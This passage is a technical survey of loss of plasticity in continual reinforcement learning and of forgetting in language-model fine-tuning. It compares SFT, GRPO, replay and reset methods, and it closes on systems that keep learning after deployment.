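For reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues used a simulated ant-like robot that earns reward mainly for moving forwards. Every two million steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, drawing the coefficient from a range of 0.02 to 2.00. The robot had to adjust its gait after each change to walk as fast as possible. Across 100 runs, a standard PPO agent did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

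Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight updates, was part of the problem. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the second average reacts much more slowly than the first. If a gradient suddenly becomes far larger, the first update is about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 times the learning rate. With both settings at 0.99, it is about 0.01/√0.01, or 0.1 times the learning rate. Making the two settings equal delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

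The standard agent also failed when the floor's friction was fixed. It improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments with such robots typically stop at three million steps, too early to show the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to the agent forgetting a good policy and to a loss of plasticity that kept it from learning one again.

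### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm stays the same throughout these runs, so the loss of plasticity must come from the weights each new task starts with. Researchers have proposed several connected explanations.

One problem is that hidden units stop responding to their input. A common type of hidden unit outputs max(0, wx + b). Suppose x measures how busy the taxi's station is, from 0 to 1. With w = 2 and b = −0.5, the unit is active whenever x exceeds 0.25. If a large update moves b to −2.5, the output is zero for every possible x. The gradient is then also zero, so further updates cannot reactivate the unit. In the scrambled-digit test, up to 25% of units stopped responding over 800 tasks at one learning rate, and with Adam the share reached about 60%.

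Growing weights can also slow learning. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain this through the effective learning rate, which measures the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, the effective rate is

η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for Adam,

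where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. When the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter with gradient descent and to half with Adam. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, come close to meeting this condition.

The features that a layer computes may also become redundant. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank,

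exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the layer's total variation (the sum of its singular values) that lies in direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, and the next task starts with little more than one useful feature.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, connect these symptoms through the curvature of the loss. In their simplified model, each training step multiplies the error in a given direction by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps remove almost all of the error where λ = 1, but leave about 90% of it where λ = 0.01. They found that the curvature at the start of new tasks had vanished in most directions before a network began to fail. They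 also proved that scrambling the pixels does not change the relevant geometry in an idealised, infinitely wide network, so the damage in the digit test seems to come from training on earlier tasks, not from the new pixel order.

These measures do not fully explain loss of plasticity. When Dohare and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the network lost more plasticity than with ordinary training, although dead units, weight size and effective rank were similar.

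### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues proposed, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training.

1. After each update, the agent revises a utility score u for every hidden unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
2. In each layer, it considers only units that have existed for more than a set number of updates, so that new units have time to become useful.
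3. It multiplies the number of these units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter exceeds 1, it picks the unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter.
4. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the agent replaces one unit about every 200 updates. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the output until training changes them.

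The method maintained plasticity over 5,000 image pairs and removed the deficit in the 100-class test. It also benefited from earlier learning, since on the 5,000th pair it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, whereas a fresh network needed about 125. On the ant problem, it worked well with a mild penalty on large weights, but results depended on the replacement rate.

The utility score reflects only current data, so continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting and could make it worse. If a unit in the taxi's network responds only to morning conditions, its utility falls to about 5% of its morning value after 300 midday updates. The unit then becomes a candidate for replacement, although the agent will need it the next morning.

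### Smaller weights and larger steps

L2 regularisation is a simpler remedy that penalises large weights, pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update. In the tests by Dohare and colleagues, it kept performance rising over 5,000 image pairs and prevented the ant's performance from collapsing. However, the penalty had to be so strong that the ant learned only a mediocre gait. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little random noise to the weights, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity in the digit test but was not markedly better than L2 on the ant.

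Prakash and colleagues combined an L2 penalty with a bonus for high effective rank, which maintained plasticity in all four of their tests, including the ant on changing floors. They also found that L2 alone failed on the image pairs and that continual backpropagation failed when classes arrived five at a time, but Dohare and colleagues had found that each method worked on the same test. Both teams searched over many settings, so the ranking of remedies seems to depend on implementation details.

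The evidence on normalisation is also mixed. In the digit test, normalisation improved early performance but led to a sharper drop later. One possible reason is that the effective learning rate falls. Normalisation prevents larger weights from producing larger signals, but the weights can still grow, and each update then has less effect.

Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their original size after each update, so that the nominal learning rate also controls the effective one. From time to time, they raise the learning rate and let it fall again. The increases can follow a fixed schedule, or a cumulative-sum test can trigger one when the loss suddenly rises.

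They tested this on an image classifier that trained for 70 passes on 10%, 50% or 100% of a data set and then for 70 more on all of it. When they rescaled the weights and raised the learning rate again, final accuracy was the same regardless of how much data the classifier started with. Without rescaling, raising the learning rate changed the network's features less and did not close the accuracy gap between classifiers that started with different amounts of data.

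On Atari games, agents recovered faster from an increase in the learning rate than from a reset, but repeated increases made learning unstable in some games, including Seaquest. Stopping the increases after the first 40 million frames greatly improved the results. This schedule makes sense for a fixed game, where most of the shift comes from the agent's own early progress, but an agent in a changing environment may need another increase at any time.

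### The price of a reset

A full reset restores plasticity by replacing all the weights with new random ones, but it also erases every skill. An agent like PPO, which discards its data, goes back to its starting performance. An agent with a large replay buffer can relearn from stored data, but only the skills that the buffer still covers. In the parking experiment, resetting the SAC agent after step 1.5 million would have erased any remaining skill at perpendicular parking, and the buffer no longer held the data to relearn it.

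Han, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *FIRE*, with past data still available during training. Full resets caused sharp but temporary drops in image classification performance. When a small language model moved to a larger body of text, a full reset gave worse results than continuing to train. Milder resets avoided the drops but restored less plasticity.

Their own method replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1:

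W_new = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

If a layer stretches its input fivefold in one direction and shrinks it to a tenth in another, the new layer keeps those directions but neither stretches nor shrinks the input along them. In reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues applied this method once, halfway through training on fixed tasks. It did better than a full reset on the Atari game Asterix and about as well on two others. The method keeps the weights close to their old values, but an agent may still lose the ability to perform an old task.

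*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) has a related aim but uses a harder test. A PPO agent cycles 20 times through four small Atari-like games, and its input channels are shuffled at each switch. Because each game returns in a different form, the test measures new learning more than retention. On a second set of arcade games, agents trained with the proposed optimiser, AdamO, kept their plasticity and earned more reward than those trained with standard methods.

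An agent can also reset its network and keep its behaviour by training the new network to imitate the old one, much as Igl and colleagues did. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to agents that learn first from a fixed data set and then from their own experience. In a maze task, they trained agents on the fixed data for 250,000 to two million updates. All had similar scores at the end of this phase, but those trained for longer had fewer active units and improved less afterwards.

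Their remedy trains a fresh network to imitate the old policy while holding a random share of the new units at their initial values, then unfreezes those units. With one standard algorithm, this raised the total score over 16 tasks from 826 to 1,119. Each run contains a single transition, and the new network imitates the old policy only on states in the stored data. Over repeated shifts, this approach would preserve an old skill only if the agent still had data from the context where that skill applied.

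### The spread of the policy's actions

The ant's decline may come from a shrinking range of exploration, a simpler cause than damage throughout its network. For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve centred on the network's output. The curve's standard deviation, σ, determines how much the agent explores and tends to shrink during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ and the largest curvature at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, these rates imply gradients 10 times as large and curvature 100 times as large, which makes an ordinary learning rate dangerously high.

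Grieco and colleagues repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. In standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, but L2 and continual backpropagation kept σ larger. They then ran standard PPO without L2 but made σ follow the path it had taken under L2. The agent earned about as much as with L2, roughly 4,000 per episode. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but reward levelled off slightly above 2,000.

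They also compared the final policies without the random variation in actions. Continual backpropagation then scored 20% lower than the other two methods, whereas Dohare and colleagues, who left the variation in, had found it the best. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why such remedies work. Their matched run is strong evidence for this for L2 on the ant, but image classifiers also lose plasticity, and they have no σ. With a small σ, the agent also hardly tries new gaits when the floor changes, so part of the ant's failure may be a lack of useful data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge this complication in reinforcement learning generally.

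If σ is the main problem, resetting it fixes the problem with little loss of learned skill, because the rest of the network stays the same. Grieco and colleagues tried this on a robot arm whose base joint they locked after training. In simulation, agents with a reset σ adapted much better than agents without one. On a real arm, with 50 target positions, the average score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without, but they tested only one trained policy per method.

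### Shifts from the agent's own learning

Two other recent studies, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), kept the environment's rules fixed, so the shift came only from the agent's own learning. The table covers only their reinforcement learning experiments.

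| Study | Change from outside the agent |
|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | Floor friction, repeatedly; none in a second test |
| Prakash and colleagues | Floor friction, repeatedly |
| *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* | Game and input channels, repeatedly |
| Grieco and colleagues | Floor friction, repeatedly; a locked joint, once |
| Huang and colleagues | Switch from stored data to live experience, once |
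| Lyle and colleagues | None |
| Han and colleagues | None |
| Wu and colleagues | None |
| Bordne and Biedenkapp | None; the amount of noise stays constant within a run |

Wu and colleagues propose that loss of plasticity has two causes. The first is a loss of rank in the matrix that determines which errors the network can reduce, which is closely related to the curvature problem described by Prakash and colleagues. The second is a weakening gradient. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the replay buffer. If the network already fits the older data, that data produces almost no gradient, so the overall gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

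The second cause lies in the data mixture, so it could weaken learning even in an undamaged network. The 1/k rule leaves out the gradient that arises when the agent's value targets change. It also fails once a buffer that holds only the latest N episodes is full, because the newest episode's share never falls below 1/N.

Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent data from the buffer more often. Each item gets the weight

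w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T),

where T sets how quickly the weight declines and w_min is its lowest value. The gains in average score ranged from 13.7% to 30.1% across the algorithms and tasks. On a simulated running humanoid, the gain was largest when the agent made five updates per step. Favouring old data instead gave worse results than uniform sampling. This supports the theory for fixed tasks, but where contexts return the method has an obvious cost: the taxi would practise least on its morning data just before the next morning.

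Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents on three simulated movement tasks. They measured plasticity by giving the value network targets slightly different from its current outputs and recording what fraction of the error it removed in a fixed number of updates.

On the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, runs with more observation noise tended to lose more plasticity, and runs with low plasticity tended to score worse. On the easier task, a two-legged runner, the networks stayed more plastic with more noise. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the harder tasks, and its advantage grew with observation noise on all three. Resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation at every noise level.

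The most severe failure occurred on the quadruped with the heaviest observation noise, where the main problem was unstable value learning. SAC trains its value estimates partly on its own estimates for later states, so errors can compound. Without resets or normalisation, the estimates diverged and the agent never recovered. The humanoid's estimates did not diverge in this way. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the divergence but allowed some loss of plasticity, whereas resets alone controlled both.

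## Forgetting when language models are trained on new tasks

Resetting a network is a reasonable remedy for loss of plasticity when the network has learned little worth keeping. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before developers train it on a particular task, so they worry more about forgetting. For example, training it on chemistry questions can make it worse at arithmetic or programming, which the developers never meant to change and may not retest.

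### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability π(y | x) of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Developers mostly use one of two ways to train such a model further, which is called fine-tuning.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers, which people or another model may have written. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or a person scores them. Training then minimises the average of

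−A(x, y) log π(y | x),

where the advantage A measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. If two out of five are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.4. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4, before rescaling, so training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely.

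GRPO is on-policy, because all its data comes from the current model. SFT on someone else's answers is off-policy.

### Less forgetting for the same gain

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights. They trained it separately on maths problems, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, to pick up a can in a simulator. They rewarded only success and did not penalise moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

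A method can appear to forget little because it has learned little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. The trade-off was worst in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. On the science questions, it persisted with SFT as model size increased from 3 to 7 to 14 billion weights.

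A month later, in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to eight billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on harder maths and on two safety benchmarks. The training answers for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the others, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

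| Model and new task | SFT | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

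SFT gained more than GRPO on instructions, so those rows do not compare the two methods at equal levels of learning. In the other four rows, the difference in forgetting is harder to attribute to unequal learning, since GRPO learned about as much as SFT or more and forgot almost nothing. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

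### Controls that point to on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, and both teams tried to find out which difference protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether it was learning from wrong answers, and found that the source of the answers mattered instead. On the science questions, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that learns from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved much like SFT.

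In their standard GRPO runs, Chen, Razin and colleagues included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original policy. Removing it left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. They conclude that the advantage affects how much a model learns more than how much it forgets. The table supports this only in part. When Qwen learned to follow instructions, it lost about half a point on other tasks for each point it gained with REINFORCE, but less than a quarter of a point with SFT.

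Their best evidence comes from experiments that kept SFT but changed the training data. When the model imitated correct answers that it had written before training began, it still forgot badly. When it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. The data can therefore come from a slightly older version of the model, which makes it cheaper to produce and easier to obtain for a deployed product such as Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code edits.

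### The nearest policy that solves the task

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. If it samples its own answers, discards the wrong ones and learns to reproduce the rest, it sees B three times as often as C. It ends up with probabilities of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The KL divergence of this new policy from the original is

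0.75 log(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 log(0.25 / 0.1) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

No policy that always answers correctly has a smaller divergence in this direction. If the developers instead use SFT to train the model to imitate only C, the probability of C rises to 1 and the divergence is log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30. Both models answer every such prompt correctly, but the second has moved much further from where it started. SFT would also reach the nearer policy if the data set contained three Bs for every C.

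Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the nearest policy that always succeeds. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so for them the theorem describes a tendency. In the example, ordinary gradient steps might favour B by more than 3 to 1, but even a model that answered only B would have a divergence of 1.20.

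The same mechanism limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. If a model gives the only correct answer with probability 0.001, a group of 64 samples contains it about 6% of the time, and the other groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. SFT can train the model on that answer directly, with a resulting divergence of 6.9 nats.

KL divergence depends on its direction, and the two teams use different directions. The theorem and the figures of 0.92 and 2.30 use KL(tuned ‖ original), which averages over the tuned model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting with KL(original ‖ tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. In the example, this is infinite for both tuned models because they never give answer A. If each wrong or abandoned answer kept a probability of 0.01, the divergence would be 2.09 for the model that reweighted its own answers and 3.25 for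 the one trained on C, so the model trained on C would still have the larger divergence.

Chen, Razin and colleagues compare the trained policy with the optimal policy rather than with the original one. SFT minimises KL(optimal ‖ trained), and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(trained ‖ optimal). To get the optimal policy, they multiply the original probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. They set β to 0.05, which makes the factor about 485 million, so the optimal policy in the example again gives B a probability of almost exactly 0.75 and C almost exactly 0.25.

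Researchers usually expect the reinforcement-learning direction of the KL divergence to cause more forgetting than the SFT direction, because it lets a policy concentrate on one part of the target. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this using one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, its overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.70 in the reinforcement-learning direction and 0.64 in the SFT direction. A policy that began with two curves could move one to the new task and leave the other in place. Its overlap with the old knowledge then barely fell in the reinforcement-learning direction, but fell by 0.12 in the SFT direction. When they moved the new task further away, the reinforcement-learning version began to forget as well.

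Such comparisons also depend on each method's training objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, SFT can lose the old behaviour entirely while reinforcement learning retains it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the SFT objective in that proof fits only new data, while the reinforcement-learning objective has a target that already includes the old behaviour.

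### How well divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their predictor on an image network small enough to train to completion under many different settings. Including copies saved partway through training, they had about 500 versions of the network per method. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone. KL(original ‖ tuned) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

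They also calculated the labels that would solve the digit task with the least divergence. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the choice of target answers can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The fit was looser for language models, at 71%.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the same divergence and forgetting. When their smallest Llama model learned the general knowledge task from its own initial answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39.3. With answers from the larger model, it lost only 28.9 points, even though the divergence was higher, at 48.4. After GRPO on Countdown the divergence was 70.6, yet the model forgot nothing. The divergence distinguishes GRPO from SFT within a task, but it predicts forgetting poorly across tasks or between kinds of SFT.

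*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of a Qwen model of the same size as the one in *RL's Razor*. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of the circuits behind its old abilities than with SFT, but learned the new scientific questions more slowly. These results may help explain forgetting that output divergence does not predict.

### Several tasks in a row

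In each of the two original studies, researchers trained a model on a single new task and then tested its older abilities. This is what usually happens when a company adapts a model once, but it doesn't show whether the damage adds up over five or thirty tasks. Tests of this in 2026 produced conflicting results.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot-control models on one simulated manipulation task after another, using GRPO and no special protection against forgetting. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Across three sets of tasks, average forgetting never exceeded 1 percentage point. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced final success on one set from 81.2% to 66.1% because it limited learning on new tasks.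 Retention stayed high in a sequence of 30 tasks.

The team then removed one ingredient at a time on that same set.

| Version | Final success rate | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, large pretrained model, LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| SFT instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small network instead of the large model | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

On-policy data was therefore necessary here but not sufficient. The small network's forgetting looks mild partly because its success rate was so low to begin with. Restricting the rank of the changes does not seem to fully explain LoRA's benefit, since a version with rank 512 changed the weights in about as many directions as full training and still forgot only 0.6 points.

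In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting. They chose five recent tasks that their models, which read both images and text, were unlikely to have seen: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the average accuracy of a model with four billion weights, first on each task just after training on it and then on all five at the end. The last column gives the difference as backward transfer, which leaves out the final task.

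| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with SFT, but they still lost 14 to 18 points. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the robot study. Hu and colleagues' models could already complete more than half of their tasks before training, and every task used the same robot actions. Luo and colleagues' model began at about 34%, and its tasks were as different as reading charts and finding a route. In the bell-curve simulation, too, forgetting was greater when the new task was further from the old one.

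Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where training measures the KL divergence. The usual penalty compares the new and old policies on prompts from the current task, although forgetting depends on their behaviour on old prompts. They prove that the loss of expected reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and D is the average divergence per token on that old task. With B = 1 and H = 200, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

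Luo and colleagues say that *RL's Razor* credits a KL penalty for the good retention, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one in that paper. The penalty reduced forgetting for the model in the table, though Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit to final accuracy across three model sizes. CPO needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and discourages further changes to them later. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%.

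*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers with the same reward can diverge from the policy learned on the previous task by very different amounts, and that these differences correlate strongly with forgetting. An ordinary reward does not favor the answers closer to that policy.

The order of tasks also matters. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), reinforcement learning on chat and then maths, or the reverse, damaged the first skill and could also limit progress on the second, especially when maths came first. By contrast, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model trained on scheduling and then on other kinds of negotiation scored higher on scheduling (0.742) than a model trained on scheduling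 alone (0.540).

Developers of general-purpose models can exploit such effects because they choose the order of training tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on human preferences first, then on instruction following, maths, code and finally software engineering. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reports that no single order is best for every model, and adds a stage of training on the model's own outputs to recover abilities that earlier stages damaged.

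### Replaying a model's own answers

Replay can also bring on-policy data into SFT. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on eight tasks in a fixed order, including classifying opinions, summarising meetings and completing code. Their method adds three steps after each task.

1. The latest model answers stored prompts from all earlier tasks.
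2. A scoring rule ranks the answers, normally by the measure used to evaluate that task.
3. The best answers join the training data for the next task.

With 5,000 training examples per task, a 10% budget allows 500 replayed answers, or about 70 from each of the seven earlier tasks when training on the eighth. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
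|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.0% | −13.93 |
| Original answers, 1% | 62.6% | −4.27 |
| Model's own best answers, 1% | 65.5% | −2.29 |
| Original answers, 10% | 66.1% | −1.37 |
| Model's own best answers, 10% | 65.9% | −0.65 |
| Model's own worst answers, 10% | 65.0% | −3.47 |

Replaying the original answers at a 10% budget achieved about 95% of the improvement in backward transfer, so most of the benefit came from having any old-task data. On-policy answers helped more when the budget was small. At 10%, they reduced forgetting more than the original answers did but left final accuracy slightly lower. Rehearsing bad answers was worse than replaying the original ones (last row), so on-policy sampling alone is not enough.

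A version that ranked answers by the model's own confidence did almost as well on average without needing correct answers for the ranking. It did poorly on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model was often confident and wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested only one order of tasks and did not use reinforcement learning.

### Why the off-policy parking agent remembered more

In the parking experiment, the off-policy agent SAC kept its first skill longer than the on-policy agent PPO. This seems to contradict the results for language models, but the results are consistent once we distinguish which tasks the data covers from whose behaviour it records.

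| Whose behaviour the data records | New task only | Old tasks included |
|---|---|---|
| The current or a very recent policy | PPO at parking: severe forgetting. GRPO on language models: often little forgetting | On-Policy Replay: very little forgetting |
| An older policy or an outside source | SFT on language models: severe forgetting | SAC at parking, while its buffer lasted, and replay of original answers: little forgetting |

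SAC kept training on old-task data from its buffer, although older policies had generated that data. SFT and GRPO on a single new task use no data from earlier tasks. They differ only in where the answers to the new prompts come from. GRPO trains on answers the model generates itself, which tends to keep the model near its starting point.

Staying near the starting policy helps only if a good policy for the new task is close to it. A pretrained language model often answers some of the new prompts correctly already, so a modest reweighting of its answers may be enough. The PPO agent had learned only one kind of parking before its long training on the next, and many small on-policy updates can move a policy far from where it started. Hu and colleagues' small network had the same weakness, as did their large model without LoRA. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study off-policy agents that keep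 collecting their own experience, as SAC does, so their results do not rule out the outcome of the parking test.

### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can also improve with experience while its weights stay fixed. Its developers can put earlier problems and feedback in its context window, the text it reads before answering, or let it keep notes in a file. (The context window is unrelated to the "context" of a changing environment.) Because the weights don't change, new experience cannot overwrite the skills stored in them, and people can delete bad notes. But the window has limited room, notes can omit something important, and outdated information may keep misleading the model.

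*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning in six domains, from software engineering to poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and gets a higher reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

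A strong model might do well on such problems without learning anything along the way. The benchmark therefore runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculates

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

This measure has the same form as the learning-speed measure of forward transfer, so a gain of 25% means experience produced a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, reached 25.4% on average, while the same model with a notepad reached 18.2%.

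Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support this only for some combinations of model and memory method. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad and 20.2% for Mem0, which retrieves selected memories. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history. Many of the margins of error overlap, and newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

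Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues separated retention from adaptation by measuring the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment and the gain on the problems that followed. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so nearly all of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from one set of conditions to the next but adapted less well to new information.

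## Systems that keep learning after deployment

Companies usually train and test a policy, then freeze its weights before customers use it. In *Position*, Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi call this "train-then-fix" and argue that many products would do better if they kept learning after deployment. Their examples include two commercial systems, Cursor Tab and Lyft's driver matching, which face changes that no experimenter designed.

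### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues use the term "measurable deployment" for settings where an agent lacks the memory, computing power or training time to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal while people use it. A coding assistant, for example, can record which suggestions programmers accept. Under these conditions the best agent keeps learning, so the problem is continual by Abel and colleagues' definition. A checkers program that plays perfectly does not qualify, because it has nothing left to learn.

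They give four reasons why a deployed agent's conditions change:

- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like.
- Outside events alter them too, as when hardware ages, seasons change or markets move.
- People revise the goal. A company or regulator may change what counts as good performance while everything else stays the same.
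- The agent meets situations that its training never covered.

According to the big world hypothesis, the world contains more than any agent can represent, so new situations can arise even if the rules never change. This is the weakest of the four reasons for endless learning, because an agent gains from learning about a new situation only if something similar happens again.

Behdin and colleagues show how freezing a policy can hurt performance, using a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing upright. Rust at the joint adds a braking force proportional to the pendulum's speed, and this force grows at an increasing rate. An agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning, but on the rusting one,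 the copies' performance declined because they had not learned to push hard enough. The same happened across 30 runs. Because the rust never recedes, the agent never again needs what it learned about a cleaner joint, so the test cannot reveal any harm from forgetting.

### Cursor Tab

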